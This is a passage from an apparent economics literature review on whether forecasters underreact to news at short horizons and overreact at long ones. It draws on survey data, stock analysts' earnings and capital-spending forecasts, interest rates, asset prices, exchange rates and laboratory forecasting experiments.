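Halperin and Mazlish consider the switch they find consistent with work on confidence by Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities for ranges of growth and inflation, which show how uncertain they think they are. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares this stated uncertainty with actual errors between 1982 and 2022. If forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly,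 the squared error divided by the variance they state should average one.

At horizons between one and two years, the ratio was between two and four, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters expected. At horizons under a year, it was below one, which means forecasters were slightly too cautious. But the estimates are imprecise. For output growth, the ratio was significantly above one only at horizons beyond six quarters, and for inflation, the 90% intervals included one at every horizon.

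Del Negro (2024), in *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?*, adds that forecasters judge current uncertainty well but cannot predict future uncertainty. Their biases seem to disappear as the date of the outcome approaches.

The resemblance to a switch in reaction is weaker than it looks, because overconfidence can cause either overreaction or underreaction. Suppose a forecaster's starting forecast and a new signal both have an error variance of 1, so the correct weight on the signal is 0.5. A forecaster who thinks the signal's error variance is only 0.5 gives it a weight of two thirds and overreacts. If the forecaster instead thinks the starting forecast's error variance is 0.5, the weight on the signal falls to one third, which is underreaction. The forecaster is equally overconfident in both cases, with squared errors averaging about 1.7 times what they expect.

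The horizons do not match closely either. Overconfidence appears between one and two years ahead, where Halperin and Mazlish's revision coefficients are close to zero. The confidence data stop at two years, and most of the overreaction Halperin and Mazlish report is at longer horizons.

### How near and distant forecasts move together

If forecasters overreact at long horizons by projecting recent events too far ahead, their long-run forecasts should follow their short-run ones. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, using individual forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of US banks, companies and consultancies. They could link each forecaster's short-run and long-run revisions between 1998 and 2006.

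When forecasters raised their forecast of the current year's GDP growth by one percentage point, they raised their forecast for seven to eleven years ahead by about 0.10 points, holding constant their revisions to the other main economic variables. For consumer price inflation, the increase was 0.08 points. If growth followed an AR(1) process, a response of 0.10 after nine years would imply a persistence of about 0.77 a year. Actual US growth is much less persistent, so by this measure the long-run forecasts overreact.

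Crump and colleagues think forecasters see the economy as a slow-moving trend plus a temporary cycle, so they do not draw that conclusion. After a surprise, a forecaster has to decide how much of it belongs to each. The part assigned to the cycle fades, but the part assigned to the trend stays in the forecast at every horizon. A long-run response of 0.10 is exactly right if a tenth of a typical growth surprise is permanent, but it is a large overreaction if almost none of the surprise is. Crump and colleagues take no position on whether the forecasts are rational, and a few decades of data contain too few changes in trend to establish how much of a typical surprise is permanent.

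They also warn against reading too much into regressions of one variable's errors on its own revisions. For 10 of the 16 variables they studied, including inflation, long-run revisions also depended on short-run revisions to other variables. A change in an inflation forecast might therefore reflect news about unemployment or interest rates, and how large the change should be depends on which it reflects. They found no such dependence for GDP growth, so the warning applies less to it.

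In *Expectation and Confusion*, Chen and Liu (2025) isolated the expected cycle in the Survey of Professional Forecasters by subtracting each person's three-year-ahead forecast from their short-run forecast. For GDP growth and unemployment, this gap and the three-year forecast moved in opposite directions, which at first appears to contradict the positive link between short-run and long-run revisions.

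The two findings are compatible, because subtracting the long-run forecast builds in a negative relationship. Suppose that short-run forecasts rise by 0.6 points on average when the three-year forecast rises by 1 point. Both forecasts rise, but the short-run forecast minus the three-year forecast falls by 0.4 points. The negative result therefore shows only that short-run forecasts move less than one for one with the three-year forecast, which means that the three-year forecast often changes for reasons that don't affect short-run forecasts.

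Chen and Liu explain this without assuming that forecasters are biased. A strong signal about the cycle can lead forecasters to conclude that they had mistaken part of the cycle for trend, so they raise their estimate of the cycle and lower their estimate of the trend. Private judgment about the long run, or noise, could also make distant forecasts move separately from near ones. In each case, revisions at the two horizons contain different news, so a difference between their coefficients need not come from the length of the horizon.

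## Do forecasts of profits, interest rates and asset returns show the same pattern?

Forecasts of national economies provide few independent tests of long-horizon errors, because a recession hits many countries at once. Company profits provide more, because thousands of firms publish results every year and much of what affects one firm does not affect the others. Stock analysts also forecast both next year's earnings and growth over several years, so researchers can compare horizons within one profession.

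### Next year's earnings and long-term growth

Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, studied forecasts of annual earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares, for fiscal years ending between 1989 and 2015. For each company, they took the median of the forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days of an annual earnings announcement. They measured how this median forecast for a given year changed from one announcement to the next, so each revision reflects a year of news, and the revised forecast is for one year ahead.

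The error-revision coefficient was 0.165, so when analysts raised a forecast by a dollar, earnings exceeded the new forecast by about 16 cents more than they otherwise would have. In the sticky-information formula, this means that forecasts keep a weight of 0.14 on the previous year's figure. That annual weight is equivalent to 0.61 a quarter, which is close to the quarterly estimate of 0.55 for US inflation.

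The typical analyst underreacts individually, unlike the typical forecaster of GDP or industrial production, so averaging across analysts does not explain the underreaction in the medians. When Bouchaud and colleagues estimated the weight separately for 6,938 analysts, the mean was 0.16, about the same as for the medians. More than a quarter of the analysts had a negative weight, which indicates overreaction, but chance probably produced some of these because there were only about 23 observations per analyst.

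Analysts' long-term forecasts predict the growth rate of earnings per share over the next three to five years. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, ranked companies by this figure each December from 1981. For the top tenth, analysts expected earnings to grow by 39% a year, but actual growth over five years averaged 11%. Most of these companies had grown quickly before the forecast, so analysts seem to have projected recent success too far ahead.

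But overreaction cannot be the only cause. It should make analysts too pessimistic about the companies at the bottom of the ranking, but they were too optimistic about those as well. This general optimism probably explains some of the 28-point gap at the top.

Regressions separate the two because constant optimism does not affect the slope. The table gives the slope from regressing the error in the growth forecast on the recent change in that forecast.

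| Change in growth forecast over the past | Error in growth over 3 years | Over 4 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Two years | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Three years | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

All the slopes are negative, and only the first is clearly indistinguishable from zero. They come from consensus forecasts, and averaging usually makes forecasts appear to underreact, so the overreaction must be strong enough to outweigh that effect. In the model that best fits these numbers, analysts raise their estimate of a company's lasting earning power by 1.44 times an earnings surprise, when 0.76 times would be correct.

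### A growth forecast can mislead

The regressions differ slightly from the standard test because this year's growth forecast starts from this year's earnings and last year's started from last year's, so the two forecasts cover different periods. A rational analyst's errors would still be unpredictable, since the analyst knows both figures. But a negative slope does not necessarily mean that analysts overreact to news about profits.

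Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million a year indefinitely. Earnings then fall to $80 million, and the evidence suggests they will recover to $90 million in four years. The analysts underreact and predict $95 million. Their forecast of growth over the four years has risen from zero to about 19%, while actual growth will be 12.5%. This looks like overreaction, because the growth forecast rose and growth then fell short of it, but the analysts responded too little to the bad news.

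Holding the current level of earnings constant partly solves this problem. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues did this in their *Internet Appendix for "Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns"* while testing a rival theory. For growth over five years, the slope on the past year's change went from −0.20 to −0.14 and the slope on the three-year change went from −0.31 to −0.17, and both remained significant. For growth over three years, none of the slopes remained significant. The evidence for overreaction is therefore fairly secure at five years and weak at three.

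The same appendix compares horizons more directly. It separately regresses the errors in the predicted level of earnings one, three and five years ahead on the same change in the growth forecast.

| Change in growth forecast over the past | Error 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.08 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| Two years | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Three years | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.21 |

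Every column uses the same news, so this comparison is cleaner than one between revisions at different horizons. In each row, the slope falls from positive to negative as the horizon lengthens, but only the bottom row has a slope that is significantly positive at one year and significantly negative at five. The sizes mean less than the signs, because an error in a growth rate compounds into a larger error in earnings after five years than after one.

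Growth forecasts show overreaction for the market as a whole as well as for individual companies. In their 2024 study, Bordalo and colleagues combined the forecasts for firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found that good news made investors too optimistic about the market.

### Evidence that underreaction grows with the horizon

Raedy, Shane and Yang (2006), in *Horizon-Dependent Underreaction in Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of the forecast horizon. They found that analysts underreacted both to earnings surprises and to other information about earnings, and that the underreaction increased with the horizon.

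They attribute this to analysts protecting their reputations. An analyst who raises a forecast and later has to lower it looks worse than one who raises it twice, even if both were equally accurate. Analysts therefore have a reason to move their forecasts only part of the way to their best estimate, and a stronger reason when later news is more likely to contradict them.

For example, suppose good news justifies raising a forecast by 10 cents a share, and an analyst is penalized twice as heavily for each cent the forecast is too high as for each cent it is too low. The analyst should choose a figure with a one-in-three chance of being too high. If the outcome is normally distributed, that figure is 0.43 standard deviations below the best estimate. With a standard deviation of 2 cents for a near-term forecast, the analyst raises it by about 9.1 cents. With a standard deviation of 8 cents for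 a more distant forecast, the increase is about 6.6 cents. Both forecasts underreact, the more distant one by more, even though the analyst has misjudged nothing.

The results above suggest that growth forecasts for the next three to five years do not underreact the most, as they should if this incentive applied equally at all horizons. Perhaps investors remember reversals in next year's earnings forecast but take little notice of a changed growth forecast whose outcome is years away. Underreaction could then increase over the horizons that investors watch closely, and overreaction could occur at longer ones. The initial increase would match the rise in Kohlhas and Walther's consensus coefficient for US output growth over the first four quarters.

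The effect of the horizon may also depend on whether news is good or bad. *Do Analysts' Forecasts Predict their own Forecast Error?*, a conference paper, reports that after bad news analysts revise their long-horizon forecasts less than their short-horizon ones, and underreact more when they do revise them. The paper attributes the excessive optimism of long-horizon forecasts to this reluctance to revise. It also reports that giving short-horizon forecasts more weight, especially after bad news, improved accuracy by about 14%.

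A single coefficient can hide such a difference. Suppose the correct response to good or bad news is one point up or down, but analysts raise their forecasts by 1.2 points after good news and lower them by only 0.6 after bad. They overreact to good news by 20% and underreact to bad news by 40%. If both kinds of news are equally common, the error-revision coefficient is +0.11, which suggests mild underreaction to both. The forecasts are also 0.3 points too high on average, which the slope does not show.

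Ham, Kaplan and Lemayian, in *Rationalizing forecast inefficiency*, compared forecasts for different periods that the same analyst issued on the same day, so that each could draw on the same information. When the forecast for the current quarter was higher, the full-year forecast tended to be too low (coefficient 0.67), and when the forecast for next year was higher, the full-year forecast tended to be too high (−0.17). Analysts apparently gave too little weight to what they knew about the near term and too much to their views about the more distant future. Ham and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because investors check near-term forecasts against results sooner, while analysts benefit more from optimism at longer horizons.

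These studies measure responses to different news, so they do not flatly contradict the finding of long-run overreaction. But they show that overreaction need not increase steadily with the forecast horizon, and that incentives can produce either overreaction or underreaction.

### Two forecasts by the same analyst

If the horizon decided the direction of the error, an analyst's forecasts of two quantities for the same company and year should err in the same direction. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, tested this with forecasts of earnings per share and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as factories and equipment). Their main sample contains 16,687 cases between 2007 and 2025 in which an analyst forecast both quantities for a company on the same day.

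In forecasts one year ahead, the individual coefficient was 0.058 for earnings and −0.072 for capital spending. The consensus coefficient was 0.107 for earnings and −0.025 for capital spending, though the latter was only marginally significant. The same people therefore underreacted when forecasting earnings and overreacted when forecasting capital spending, at the same horizon. Averaging cannot explain the difference, because it also appears in individual forecasts.

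Banerjee and colleagues then used all the available forecasts to compare horizons:

| Forecast | Individual, 1–2 years | Individual, 3 years or more | Consensus, 1–2 years | Consensus, 3 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.03 | −0.29 |
| Capital spending | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.33 |

All the coefficients fall as the horizon lengthens, but only those for earnings change sign. Forecasts of capital spending overreact even at the shortest horizon, and overreact more at longer ones. The sign therefore depends on the coefficient's value at the shortest horizon as well as on the length of the horizon. Knowing only that a forecast looks two years ahead is not enough to tell which way to correct it.

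The decline is less certain for individual forecasts of capital spending, where the coefficient fell by less than 0.04 and the standard error of the long-horizon estimate is 0.05. For individual forecasts of earnings, the coefficient fell by about 0.15, roughly two and a half standard errors. The declines for consensus forecasts of both variables are clearer still.

The large consensus declines may be exaggerated, though. Banerjee and colleagues measured each company's errors and revisions relative to its own average to remove permanent differences between companies. With few years per company, this can push the coefficient down, because earnings that beat the forecast in one year create an error for that year and lead analysts to raise their forecasts the next. At one year, the same adjustment lowered the consensus coefficient for earnings from 0.107 to 0.047. The long-horizon sample also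 differs from the short one because few analysts forecast far ahead. It has about 13,000 individual earnings forecasts, compared with 201,000 for one and two years. Noise could also account for some of the decline if, as de Silva and Thesmar (2021) argue in *Noise in Expectations*, analysts rely more on noisy default figures at longer horizons.

Banerjee and colleagues think forecasts of earnings and capital spending differ because analysts are more accountable for the former. Analysts enjoy believing that their information is good, but acting on that belief makes their forecasts less accurate. Investors judge them on earnings, which companies report soon and prominently, so analysts have more to lose from exaggerated confidence, and the desire to stay close to other analysts has the stronger effect. Few people check forecasts of capital spending, so analysts risk less by overrating their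 information. On this account, the horizon matters because feedback on long-horizon forecasts is slow and easy to explain away, and these forecasts should overreact less if investors scrutinise them closely.

Experience has a similar effect to distance. For earnings, the individual coefficient was 0.080 among analysts who had recently begun to follow a company and 0.063 among the others. For capital spending, it was −0.044 among the newcomers and −0.078 among the others. The more experienced analysts' earnings forecasts were closer to the rational benchmark, but their spending forecasts were further from it, which is hard to explain if analysts simply learn from their mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that senior analysts face less scrutiny.

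The type of news may matter as well. Ke (2024), cited by Banerjee and colleagues, studied analysts' reports and found that overreaction was more common on topics such as strategy and product development than on topics that analysts discuss mainly in accounting figures. The relationship was especially strong in long-horizon forecasts. If long-horizon forecasts depend more on strategy and short-horizon ones more on accounts, part of the apparent effect of horizon comes from the type of news.

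### A bond's maturity is not a forecast horizon

Interest rate forecasts seem to show a similar pattern, but across bond maturities (the time until the borrower repays) rather than forecast horizons. Banerjee and colleagues report d'Arienzo's finding (2020) that forecasts of long-term interest rates overreact significantly more than forecasts of short-term rates. A forecast of the ten-year Treasury yield three months from now has a three-month horizon, as does a forecast of the three-month bill rate on the same date.

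Maturity does involve the distant future indirectly. A bond's yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over its life, plus compensation for risk. If the short-term rate follows an AR(1) process with persistence ρ a year, and compensation for risk does not change, then a one-point rise in the short-term rate should raise the n-year yield by

(1 − ρⁿ) / (n × (1 − ρ)) points

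If short-term rates have a persistence of 0.8, the ten-year yield should rise by 0.45 points. But if investors believe the persistence is 0.9, the yield rises by 0.65 points. The bond market then overreacts because investors overestimate how long high short-term rates will last.

A survey of forecasters may not reveal this mistake. Suppose the forecasters share it and had previously expected both rates to be at their means. After the one-point rise, they expect the short-term rate to be 0.9 points above its mean a year later and the ten-year yield to be 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.59 points, above its mean. On average, the short-term rate turns out to be only 0.8 points above its mean. Investors still price bonds in the same way, so the ten-year yield is 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52 points, above its mean. Both distances from the mean are a ninth smaller than forecast, so the error-revision coefficient is −0.11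 at both maturities.

A shared mistake about persistence therefore cannot by itself explain stronger overreaction for long-term rates. Forecasters might also expect investors to price bonds as if persistence were 0.9 when investors actually use 0.8. The ten-year yield would then be 0.36 points above its mean, compared with a forecast of 0.59. Its coefficient would be −0.39, while the coefficient for the short-term rate would stay at −0.11. Both forecasts look one year ahead, so the difference between them is not a horizon effect. To find a horizon effect, researchers would have to compare forecasts of the same yield for different future dates.

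### What market prices imply about the distant future

Researchers can infer what investors expect from market prices, without a survey. Giglio and Kelly (2018) found that prices of long-maturity financial claims fluctuate too much relative to prices of short-maturity ones in a range of markets, including the market for claims whose value depends on how volatile the stock market will be up to a given date. *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations* (Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus, 2023) builds on this work.

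For such claims, maturity is closer to a forecast horizon, because today's price reflects what investors expect to happen before the claim matures. If long-maturity prices respond to news more than is justified by the persistence that short-maturity prices imply, investors seem to overestimate how long the news will matter. However, prices also include compensation for risk, and a change in that compensation would move long-maturity prices even if investors forecast correctly.

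Gandhi and colleagues studied expectations of stock returns. Actual returns are so erratic that they are a poor test of whether an expectation was reasonable, so the researchers compared investors' expectations with their later ones. Suppose investors expect stocks to return 3% over the next six months and 7% over the next year. Their forward expectation, the return this implies for the second half of the year, is about 4%. Six months later, they should on average expect 4% for the six months ahead. If high forward expectations are usually followed by lower expectations for the same period, they were too high by the investors' own later standard.

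The researchers applied this test to options on 20 stock indices, the Livingston survey of economists and a survey of chief financial officers. When the forward expectation was one percentage point higher, the later expectation fell short of it by another 0.34 points in the options data, 0.19 points in the Livingston survey and 0.15 points in the survey of financial officers. These figures are slopes on the level of an expectation, so they measure how far expectations were too extreme rather than the response to a revision.

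The size of the shortfall depends on how the regression is specified. A similar regression, with the later expectation as the outcome, gave slopes of 0.88, 0.68 and 0.63. Those would imply shortfalls of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.37 points, which reverses the ranking of the three sources. The three sources agree on the direction of the effect, and that direction is better established than the size of the effect in any one of them.

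The errors were especially visible in crises. In 2008 and 2020, investors required much higher returns to hold stocks and expected this to continue for years, but within a year their expectations had almost returned to normal. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that such errors explain nearly half of the fall in stock prices in 2008 and nearly all of it in 2020, but only about a tenth of the usual variation in prices relative to dividends.

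This evidence fits the idea that people expect current conditions to last too long, but it does not show a switch from underreaction to overreaction at longer horizons. The options and Livingston results concern expectations only six months ahead, a horizon at which consensus forecasts of output and earnings mostly underreact. These results fit better with Halperin and Mazlish's finding that economic forecasts are too extreme at every horizon. The test also cannot show which of two inconsistent expectations is wrong. After a crisis, the earlier expectation may have been too high, or investors may have relaxed too soon.

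### Exchange rates

By contrast, when Froot and Ito (1989) compared survey expectations of exchange rates across horizons, they found that short-horizon expectations overreact relative to long-horizon ones.

Suppose a currency rises 10% above its usual value, and forecasters expect it to be 9.5% above after three months and 6% above after a year. If 95% of the deviation remained each quarter, the currency would still be about 8.1% above after a year. The three-month forecast therefore implies a persistence of 0.95 a quarter, while the one-year forecast implies only 0.88. In the long-run overreaction that other studies report, implied persistence typically rises with the horizon instead.

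The finding is only relative, because the comparison does not include outcomes. The one-year forecast of 6% overreacts if the currency is on average 4% above its usual value a year later, and underreacts if it is 8% above. The finding is therefore compatible with overreaction or underreaction at either horizon, but not with the idea that people always project recent changes more strongly into the distant future than into the near future.

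## What happens when people forecast a process the experimenter controls?

Experiments avoid the main uncertainties of survey data because researchers can generate a series by computer, show every participant its history, and calculate the best forecast at any horizon. Afrouzi and colleagues did this with more than 1,600 people.

In February 2017, the experimenters recruited 207 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each to an AR(1) process with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Every process had a mean of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 20, but participants knew only that it was a "stable random process". Each participant saw 40 past values on a graph and then, in each of 40 rounds, forecast the next two values before a new one appeared.

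Each forecast earned up to 100 points, and the score fell steadily to zero as the error grew to 20. Someone who always gave the best forecast could expect about 2,800 points, worth nearly $5 on top of a fixed payment of $1.80. Participants averaged about 2,000 points.

### One period ahead

The table compares the true persistence with the persistence implied by participants' forecasts of the next value.

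| True persistence | Implied persistence | Excess response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The *Internet Appendix* to the published article by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues gives the same figures for the four middle rows, with standard errors of 0.06 or less. If a series with a persistence of 0.2 had just risen to 20, the best forecast of the next value was 4, but participants' forecasts averaged about 12. Implied persistence rises with true persistence, so participants did adjust to the process they faced, but too little. Overreaction was therefore greatest where the latest value was least informative.

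Participants overreacted slightly even in the last row, where shocks are permanent, although this does not show up in implied persistence alone. When the researchers also took account of the four previous values, the weight on the latest value was 1.16 and the weight on the one before it was −0.19. Participants therefore expected roughly a sixth of the latest change to continue, when the best forecast was the latest value.

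Participants had enough data to forecast better. A simple regression using only the values that had appeared so far produced forecasts with almost exactly the right persistence. The gap between these forecasts and the participants' did not shrink much over the 40 rounds, so experience with the series helped little.

A lack of statistical training does not explain the result either. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science. They told about half of them that the series was an AR(1) process with a fixed mean and persistence, but not the values of either. When the true persistence was 0.2, implied persistence was 0.65 among the informed students and 0.56 among the others. When the true persistence was 0.6, the figures were 0.88 and 0.86. Neither difference was statistically significant.

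Higher pay made no difference either. Some participants completed 40 rounds at a high rate of pay and 40 at a low rate, in random order, and overreacted about equally in both. This matters because most people worked fast, spending less than seven minutes on the forecasts in the first experiment, or about ten seconds a round. Professional forecasters take longer and know more about what they are forecasting, so their bias may differ in size.

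The experiment also shows some underreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a formula in which people move only part of the way from their previous forecast to the best one, and estimated a weight of 0.14 on the previous forecast. Bouchaud and colleagues found the same weight in analysts' forecasts of annual earnings, where underreaction prevails. In an earlier version of the experimental research, *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation* (2018), Landier, Ma and Thesmar also found both underreaction and overreaction to recent values, but the overreaction was much stronger. Participants and analysts may therefore differ more in how strongly something else pulls them towards the latest value than in how much they stick to old forecasts.

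### Two, five and ten periods ahead

Afrouzi and colleagues asked another 128 people to forecast one and five periods ahead, and in 2021 they asked 184 more to forecast one and ten periods ahead. Each person made both forecasts from the same history. A difference between the near and distant forecasts therefore cannot come from differences between forecasters or in their information, though in a survey it might.

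The correct response shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so Afrouzi and colleagues converted each response to an implied persistence per period before comparing horizons. They regressed the forecasts for each horizon h on the latest value and took the hth root of the slope.

On this measure, people overreacted at all the longer horizons, and the gap between implied and true persistence grew with the horizon. But taking the root can create such an increase by itself. Suppose the true persistence is zero and people respond to the latest value by 0.45 at every horizon. Their implied persistence is then 0.45 at one period ahead, 0.67 at two, 0.85 at five and 0.92 at ten, although their forecast is the same at every horizon and misses the benchmark by the same amount.

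Subtracting the correct response from the actual one avoids this problem. In the 2021 experiment, people using the ordinary screen overreacted by 0.15 one period ahead and by 0.21 two periods ahead, averaged over all the processes. The root alone therefore does not explain the increase, at least over the first two periods.

A mistaken but consistent belief about persistence cannot explain the results at long horizons. When the true persistence was 0.2, participants' one-period forecasts implied a persistence of 0.62. Someone who believed that figure would expect less than 1% of a deviation from the mean to remain after ten periods, so their ten-period forecast would hardly react to the latest value. Participants still overreacted at that horizon. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute this to people letting the latest value change their view of the long-run mean.

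These results support only the weaker claim, that overreaction increases with the horizon, because one-period forecasts already overreacted in every process except the one with permanent shocks.

However, the experiment cannot rule out a switch in actual economic forecasts, because it leaves out most of the conditions that might cause underreaction. Participants saw the latest value exactly, had only one series to watch and had no reputation to protect. When Afrouzi and colleagues examined stock analysts' forecasts of company sales one quarter ahead, they found underreaction for most companies, whereas near-term forecasts in the experiment typically showed overreaction. In both settings, the coefficient was lower where the series was less persistent.

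### Drawing attention away from the latest value

If people overreact because the latest value dominates their thinking, drawing their attention to other information should reduce the overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues tested this in two ways in the 2021 experiment. Some participants saw a red line across the graph at zero, the true mean. Others had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before they could enter a forecast. The table shows how much each group's response to the latest value exceeded the correct response.

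| Screen | One period ahead | Two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Red line at the mean | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Click on an old value | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both changes removed most or all of the overreaction one period ahead. Two periods ahead, the red line removed all of it, while clicking had a smaller and only marginally significant effect. When the researchers compared forecasts with actual outcomes instead of the benchmark, the reductions were similar, but some overreaction remained in every group.

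The red line may have worked by providing information, since it showed participants where the series tends to return. Clicking is a better test of attention because the old value was already on the screen. That value was also nearly useless for forecasting, since even with a persistence of 0.8, only about a tenth of a deviation remains after ten periods. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the mean was zero. The excess response fell from about 0.33 to between 0.23 and 0.26, depending on the estimation method, and neither reduction was significant at the 5% level. Knowing the mean seems to help less than seeing it while forecasting.

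The horizon did not change in any of these comparisons, yet the bias ranged from substantial to almost zero. The size of the overreaction at a given horizon therefore depends on how people see the data, and an estimate from one display or survey form may not apply to another.

### Adding private signals

Duffy and colleagues restored imperfect private information, one of the missing conditions. In June 2024 they divided 124 students at the University of Osaka equally among four treatments, which varied the persistence of the series (0 or 0.6) and whether participants received a private signal about its current value. In each of 40 periods, participants forecast the current value, which they could not yet see, and the next one.

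Unlike Afrouzi and colleagues, they fully described the process to participants, including its formula, its persistence, its long-run mean of 75 and the size of the shocks. Participants had to answer test questions about it correctly before they could start. The noise in each signal had the same standard deviation as the shocks, so the correct weight on the signal was 0.5.

The error-revision coefficients in the table concern forecasts of the current value, and the consensus is the median forecast.

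| Treatment | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient | Implied persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private signals, persistence 0 | −0.31 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Private signals, persistence 0.6 | −0.32 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| No signals, persistence 0 | −0.68 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| No signals, persistence 0.6 | −0.38 | −0.46 | 0.76 |

Individuals overreacted in all four treatments. The most striking result is in the third row, where participants changed their forecasts even though they had enough information to know that the best forecast was 75 in every period.

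The consensus forecast underreacted only when people had private signals. Without them it too overreacted, though the coefficient of −0.46 is less than two standard errors from zero. In the treatments with signals, 55 of the 59 participants for whom Duffy and colleagues could estimate a coefficient overreacted. The experiment therefore reproduces the near-term underreaction found in consensus surveys, even though hardly any individuals underreacted.

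Duffy and colleagues then asked why these 55 people overreacted. They compared each person's implied persistence with the truth, and the weight each person gave to the signal with the correct weight of 0.5:

| What the person overestimated | Persistence 0 | Persistence 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only persistence | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Only the signal's precision | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Both | 17 | 6 | 23 |
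| Neither | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Participants overestimated persistence in 80% of cases, while overconfidence in the signal was the only cause in 13%. Duffy and colleagues conclude that overestimated persistence is the main explanation. Participants also overreacted in the treatments without signals, which supports this conclusion because overconfidence in a signal could not have been the cause there.

The 13% understates the role of overconfidence, because 30 of the 55 people gave the signal too much weight, most of them while also overestimating persistence. The classification also inflates both groups. It counts any estimate even slightly above the true value, so chance alone would put about half of unbiased people in each group. With a persistence of 0.6, 20 of 29 people overestimated persistence and 12 overestimated the signal's precision. Only the first figure is above what chance would produce.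 The evidence for overconfidence is stronger with a persistence of zero. In the model that Duffy and colleagues use, overestimated persistence alone would then give a coefficient of zero, but the actual coefficient was −0.31.

Implied persistence also means something slightly different in the study by Duffy and colleagues, who measured how closely each person's forecast of the next value followed their forecast of the current one. Someone with a groundless hunch that both values would be high would seem to believe in persistence without having reacted to any observation. Also, in the treatment with signals and a true persistence of 0.6, the estimate of 0.68 is not statistically distinguishable from the true value.

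Participants made poor use of their signals. When the persistence was zero, a signal should have cut a correct forecaster's average squared error by about half. It reduced participants' error by 9%, which was not statistically significant. With a persistence of 0.6, the reduction was 26%. Everyone in a treatment faced the same 40 values, so each consensus result in particular depends on a single short series.

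### Splitting the information across two series

Professional forecasters rarely watch one series alone. To test whether this matters, He and Kučinskas (2024), in *Expectation Formation with Correlated Variables*, asked people to forecast a series A. One group saw only A's past values, and the other also saw a related series B. In the study's preregistration, *Complexity and Under-vs. Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (2019), B is a leading indicator, meaning its movements help predict later movements in A.

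Adding a useful indicator would normally make A easier to predict, which would confuse the comparison. He and Kučinskas therefore constructed the series so that A was equally predictable and equally persistent for both groups. People who used all their information correctly would have been equally accurate in either group.

Those who saw two series were significantly less accurate and underreacted more. He and Kučinskas estimate that people underestimated the correlation between the series and paid little attention to its actual strength. In an earlier version of the paper, *Complexity and Expectation Formation* (2019), they report that people overreacted to A itself but underreacted to B, and underreacted overall.

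Together, the two errors can produce either overreaction or underreaction. Suppose the best forecast of A is 0.3 times A's latest deviation plus 0.5 times B's, but people use weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If only A rises by one point, they raise their forecast by 0.5 instead of 0.3, so they overreact. If both rise by one point, they raise it by 0.7 instead of 0.8, so they underreact.

This result suggests how forecasts could switch from underreaction to overreaction at longer horizons without the horizon being the direct cause. A forecaster predicting next quarter's growth has dozens of relevant indicators, including retail sales, job figures and business surveys. Few of these help much in predicting growth eight years ahead, so the forecaster may rely mainly on recent growth itself. If people neglect indicators and overuse the series they are forecasting, they could underreact when predicting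 next quarter and overreact when predicting eight years ahead. He and Kučinskas did not test this, but their treatments show that the amount of underreaction can change while the persistence and predictability of the outcome stay the same.

### When the forecasts determine the outcome

In all of these experiments, people's predictions had no effect on the next value. In asset markets, investors who expect a higher price buy more, which pushes the price up. Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022) studied forecast horizons in such a market in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?*, and their result at first seems to contradict the finding that distant forecasts are worse.

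The experiment had 63 markets and 240 participants, in groups of ten, at the University of Amsterdam. The asset was an imaginary chicken that laid a fixed number of eggs and had a 5% chance of dying each period. These two numbers determine what a chicken is worth, which economists call its fundamental price. A chicken that lays two eggs a period, for example, is worth 38 eggs. Participants forecast either the price in the next period or the average price over the next ten, and a computer traded for them based on their forecasts.

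In markets where everyone forecast one period ahead, prices moved far from the fundamental price, sometimes reaching several times its level before crashing. The average gap between the two was 56 percentage points larger than in markets where everyone forecast ten periods ahead. Giving three of the ten participants the longer horizon removed most of this difference.

The horizon had this effect partly because it changed how strongly forecasts influenced the price. If everyone expected a price 10 eggs above the fundamental price, the actual price was 9.5 eggs above it in the short-horizon markets and about 7.5 in the long-horizon ones. A shared mistake was therefore almost self-fulfilling at the short horizon, and participants who followed a trend could stay nearly right while the price moved away from the fundamental price. At the long horizon, the same forecasts were off by about 2.5 eggs,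 which gave participants there more reason to reconsider. Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed more, so they were less likely to follow a trend together.

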